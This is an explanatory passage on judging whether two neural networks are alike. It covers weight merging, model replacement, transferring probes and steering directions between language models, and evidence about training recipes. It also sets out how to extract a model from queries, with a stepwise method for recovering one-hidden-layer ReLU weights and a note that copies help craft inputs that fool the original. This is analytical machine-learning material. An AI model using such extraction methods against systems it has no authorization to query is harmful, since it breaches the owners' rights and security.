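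Averaging would be useful when two organisations hold different data and cannot share them. Ainsworth and colleagues tested this case by splitting the CIFAR-100 images into two skewed halves. One had 20% of the images from classes 0 to 49 and 80% of those from classes 50 to 99, and the other had the rest. They trained a ResNet20 on each half, aligned the two networks by weight matching, which needs no data, and averaged their weights.

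| Compared with | How the merged network did on the combined test data |
|---|---|
| Either parent | Lower loss and more reliable probabilities, but no gain in accuracy |
| Average without matching | Much better |
| Ensemble of the two parents | Worse overall, with similarly reliable probabilities and half the memory and computation |
| One network trained on all the data | Worse |

Loss can improve while accuracy does not, because confident mistakes add heavily to it. A network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.001 has a loss of 6.9 on that image. Raising that probability to 0.1 cuts the loss to 2.3, but the network may still pick the wrong class. The merger therefore helped anyone who uses the probabilities, but not someone who needs only the top label.

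Ainsworth and colleagues ask whether merging makes networks forget rare examples, and recommend auditing any merged model before use. Such forgetting would barely change the overall barrier. If one kind of input makes up 1% of the data and the averaged network's loss on it is 2 higher than the parents', the overall loss rises by only 0.02. Measuring the barrier separately for each group that matters is safer.

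### Replacing a network that is in use

A new network can replace an old one without affecting users or connected systems if it gives the same outputs on the inputs that will occur. This holds regardless of the distance between their weights, the loss barrier or their CKA. Eaton and colleagues note that changing predictions without improving accuracy can disrupt systems built around the earlier model.

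Which outputs to compare depends on which ones the connected systems use. Matching labels are enough for a program that sorts photographs into folders, but a program that sends every case with a score below 0.9 to a human reviewer needs matching scores.

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, show how much measured agreement depends on the choice of inputs. They labelled the Fashion-MNIST clothing images with an existing classifier, trained new networks on those labels, with ten runs per condition, and measured agreement on three kinds of input.

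| Inputs | Same seeds, only processor rounding varies | Different seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| Test images altered to fool the original classifier | 73.6% | 67.1% |
| Random noise | 65.7% | 60.2% |

A shop that sorts its own product photographs can ignore the last row, because nobody will send it random noise. The middle row matters if anyone has a reason to fool the classifier. Jagielski and colleagues also found that agreement was easiest to achieve on images typical of their class, so unusual images are worth testing separately.

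A random sample contains few inputs of any rare kind. Suppose that 1% of inputs are of a rare kind, and that two networks agree on all 10,000 inputs in a random sample. We can then be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than 0.03% of inputs overall. But only about 100 of the sampled inputs were rare, so the upper limit on disagreement for the rare kind is about 3%. Lowering that limit to 0.3% takes 1,000 rare inputs, which one would have to collect deliberately.

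Output agreement does not justify replacing a network with another one if others will train it further. Yang and Park's transformers had similar pretraining losses but differed greatly after fine-tuning on questions that mixed the two groups of cities.

### Carrying a probe, a steering direction or an explanation across

A researcher may have found a direction w in one network's activations that indicates whether a statement is true. The researcher can use w as a probe, scoring each activation vector h by w·h, or for steering, adding w to h to push the network towards the concept of truth. Moving the probe or steering vector to another network requires a map between the two networks' activations, followed by a test in the new network.

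The two uses need different maps. Suppose that activations in network B are approximately M·h + b, where h holds the activations in network A for the same input. The constant b cancels when one takes the difference between two activation vectors, so a steering vector v becomes Mv. A probe has to give B's activations the score that it gave A's, so one first translates B's activations back to A with a reverse map R. The score w·(Rh_B) equals (Rᵀw)·h_B, so the probe becomes Rᵀw. (A constant in the reverse map only shifts every score equally.)

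In the rescaled copy of f, the first unit's activation is a tenth of its original value. The steering vector (1, 1) for f becomes (0.1, 1) in the copy, while the probe (1, 1) becomes (10, 1). The cosine between the two new vectors is only about 0.2, so applying the steering rule to the probe would give a very different direction from the correct one, even though the two networks compute the same function.

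Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested both kinds of transfer between LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, three language models from different families. They fitted linear maps on 12,800 neutral texts without concept labels, then compared each transferred direction with the receiving model's own.

| Concept | Carried probe: share of above-chance performance kept | Carried steering direction: share of effect kept |
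|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness and sentiment (12 transfers) | 81% to 91% | 44% to 93% |
| "Unknown", for questions the model cannot answer (6 transfers) | 89% to 96% | 30% to 79% |

Probes were measured by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random example with the concept higher than a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5. If the receiving model's own probe has an AUROC of 0.97, a probe transferred from another model that keeps 85% of the margin above 0.5 has an AUROC of 0.90.

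Probes transferred better than steering directions in 11 of the 12 transfers for truthfulness and sentiment. But 9 of the 12 were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance, mostly because steering kept between 50% and 80% of its effect. AUROC also overstates how well the probes transferred, because the models' own probes already scored close to the maximum of 1. On a scale without that ceiling, transferred probes kept 65% to 79% of their performance. The maps fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text, which may explain some of the loss in steering.

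These results suggest that models need not agree in their outputs for a probe to transfer between them. The three models agreed only moderately on which questions they could not answer (Cohen's kappa of 0.56 to 0.65), yet the probes for "unknown" transferred best. A probe that works well may still be a poor steering direction, even within one model. Sadeghi and Becker steered for truthfulness with the best probe and with the difference between the average activations for true and false answers, at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. Steering with the probe had only 21% to 64% as much effect.

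Transfer between models in the same family can also be uneven. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, moved probes from a Pythia model with 70 million weights to one with 160 million. The moved probes were about as accurate as probes trained on the larger model. They also moved steering vectors, which change the language a model replies in, from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B. For some languages the moved vector worked about as well as the larger model's own, and for others it hardly worked, so an average success rate would have described few of the languages.

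A high CKA score does not replace these tests. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) predicted one language model's activations from another's for 42 ordered pairs of models, and scored the predictions by nearest-neighbour search. On one nearest-neighbour measure, for models of similar size, choosing layers by CKA scored 0.54, pairing layers at the same relative depth scored 0.73, and learning the correspondence scored 0.83. Part of the CKA version's poor result may come from blending layers in fixed proportions. The learned correspondence also worked better than the alternatives for transferring a probe for false answers and a steering intervention between models.

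Almudévar and Ortega show that a more flexible map can make more layers count as aligned, so it makes sense to test alignment with the kind of map that the transfer will use.

Explanations are harder to transfer between models than directions are. The closest thing to a transferable explanation is a sparse autoencoder, a learned dictionary that breaks a layer's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Chen and colleagues found that a dictionary transferred to a larger model did better than chance but clearly worse than one trained on that model. Training that started from the transferred dictionary still reached high quality with 30% to 50% less computation on the Pythia models.

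An explanation that names particular units needs a counterpart for each one in the other network. Konda traced the classification of elliptic curves to 20 units in one transformer. To apply that account to another of the 50, one would match the units by their activations, swap the matched units' activations between inputs, and check that the answers change as the account predicts. The account may not carry over, because the stitching experiments of Csiszárik and colleagues suggest that units in separately trained networks do not usually correspond one to one. These transfer experiments also used different models, not two runs of one recipe. Transfer between runs is probably easier, but each item would still need its own test.

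### Saying that a finding holds for a training recipe

A claim about a training recipe covers networks that nobody has trained. A similarity score between two existing runs cannot establish such a claim, because a third run may differ from both and the score may not depend on the feature the claim is about. One has to train more networks and check whether the claim holds for each.

The number of runs limits how strong a claim about a training recipe can be. By the same calculation as for test inputs without a disagreement, if every run shows a finding, the share of future runs that lack it is, with 95% confidence, below about 45% after five independent runs, 26% after ten and 6% after fifty. Attention to prime positions appeared in all 50 of Konda's transformers, so we can expect it in at least 94% of runs of that recipe. The account of the 20 units comes from one network, so up to 95% of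 runs could lack what it describes. It therefore gives almost no evidence about the recipe, however closely the 50 networks agree in their answers.

When a finding varies between training runs, researchers need the whole range of results. Only 15 of Yang and Park's 278 transformers reached 30% accuracy on the mixed questions. A researcher who trained one network would have had about a 5% chance of seeing this ability, and one who trained five, about a 24% chance of seeing it at least once. Either could easily have concluded that the training recipe never produces it.

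The runs must also vary everything the claim is meant to cover. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT 100 times from the same pretrained weights, so their results apply to fine-tuning from that checkpoint. A claim about BERT pretraining needs several pretraining runs. If there are only five, fine-tuning each of them 20 times does not make up for the small number.

### Judging a copy made from queries

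Someone who can only send inputs to a network and read its answers may still be able to copy it, which is called model extraction. Whether the copy succeeds depends on its purpose, and Jagielski and colleagues distinguish three standards for success.

| Standard | What the copy must do | A purpose it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | Give the correct answer at least as often as the original | Getting a working model cheaply |
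| Fidelity | Give the original's answers, including its mistakes, on a chosen kind of input | Preparing inputs that will fool the original |
| Functional equivalence | Give the original's output on every possible input | Inspecting what the original computes internally |

Accuracy and fidelity conflict whenever the original model makes mistakes. If the original is right on 90% of inputs, a copy that is always right has a fidelity of only 90%. The stricter standard of identical weights cannot be met, because one cannot determine from queries the order of the hidden units or how each one is scaled.

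The usual way to copy a network is to train a new one on the original's outputs. Jagielski and colleagues did this with an image classifier that its developers had trained on a billion Instagram photographs. They queried it with the ImageNet training images and trained a large ResNet on the results. With five predictions allowed per image, the copy's fidelity was 96.2%. But the same architecture trained on ordinary ImageNet labels, without querying the original, reached 95.1%. Most of the fidelity evidently came from doing the same task well, so a fidelity figure means little without such a baseline.

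Training a copy on the original's answers rarely gives perfect fidelity, because the copy also depends on its own seed and on rounding. Jagielski and colleagues found 93.4% agreement between runs on clothing images, and conclude that even someone with the original's exact training data could not exceed it. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites that figure as the maximum fidelity reached in such a study. It seems better to treat it as the limit of one training procedure, because Jagielski and colleagues reached 95% in preliminary experiments on the same dataset, and 96.5% when the copy also had to match how the original's outputs respond to small changes in the input.

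Recovering the weights directly avoids this problem. Like Phuong and Lampert's proof, it uses the folds in a ReLU network's function, where the slope changes. For a network with one hidden layer, the method is as follows:

1. Move along a straight line through the space of inputs, querying as you go, and find each point where the slope changes.
2. At each such point, measure the change of slope in every input direction. This gives one unit's input weights, up to a common factor.
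3. Use further queries to find out on which side of the point the unit is active.
4. With the hidden layer known, solve for the output weights by least squares.

The network relu(2x − 2) + 3·relu(−x) has slope −3 for negative x, 0 between 0 and 1, and 2 above 1. The change of 2 at x = 1 is the product of the first unit's input and output weights, and the change of 3 at x = 0 is the absolute value of the second unit's product. The queries cannot determine how either product is split between the two weights, but every split gives the same function.

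On handwritten digits, this method produced copies that gave the same label as the original on every test image for networks with up to 50,000 weights, and on all but 2 of 10,000 images for networks with 100,000. It took between about 150,000 and 1.2 million queries. Jagielski and colleagues then kept the recovered hidden layer almost fixed and trained the rest, which gave 99.3% fidelity at 400,000 weights. Inputs built to make these copies misclassify also made the originals misclassify every time.

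A copy trained on a model's answers is fitted only to the queried inputs and can be wrong on others. Recovered weights determine the output for every input and let one examine the hidden units, as far as the function determines them. But the recovery method needs unrounded scores at high numerical precision and works only on networks with one hidden layer. In deeper networks, it is hard to tell which layer caused a change of slope, and small errors grow from layer to layer.

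Without assumptions about the network, queries alone cannot establish functional equivalence. Jagielski and colleagues show that a network nine units wide can output 0 for all but one in about 17 million combinations of three pixel values, so a tester might never find the exception. Even when both sets of weights are known, deciding whether two networks compute the same function is NP-hard in general.

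### Permitted claims

The table sets out which claims each criterion supports. No criterion supports a claim about a training recipe, which always takes repeated runs.

| Criterion | Access needed | Claim supported | Claim not supported | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned weight distance | All weights of both networks | If the distance is zero, the networks compute the same function on every input, so a copy is functionally equivalent | Networks with distant weights compute different functions | Most of the distance between ordinary runs remains after matching |
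| Straight low-loss path | All weights, and inputs with correct answers | The average of the weights will work on data like those tested | The networks give the same answers or compute them in the same way | In very wide networks, two separate computations can run side by side |
| Similar representations | Activations of both networks on the same inputs | A probe or steering direction may transfer, so it is worth testing | The transferred item works, or the networks give the same answers | A few outlying inputs or high-variance directions can decide the score |
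| Stitching, in both directions | Layers one can run separately, and inputs to train and test the connecting map | Each network's late layers can use the other's early layers for the tested task | The networks rely on the same features | Layers trained on shapes can sort colours |
| Output agreement | Outputs only | One network can replace the other on the tested kinds of input, or a copy has high fidelity there | The networks match internally, on other inputs or after further training | Random samples miss rare inputs and backdoors |
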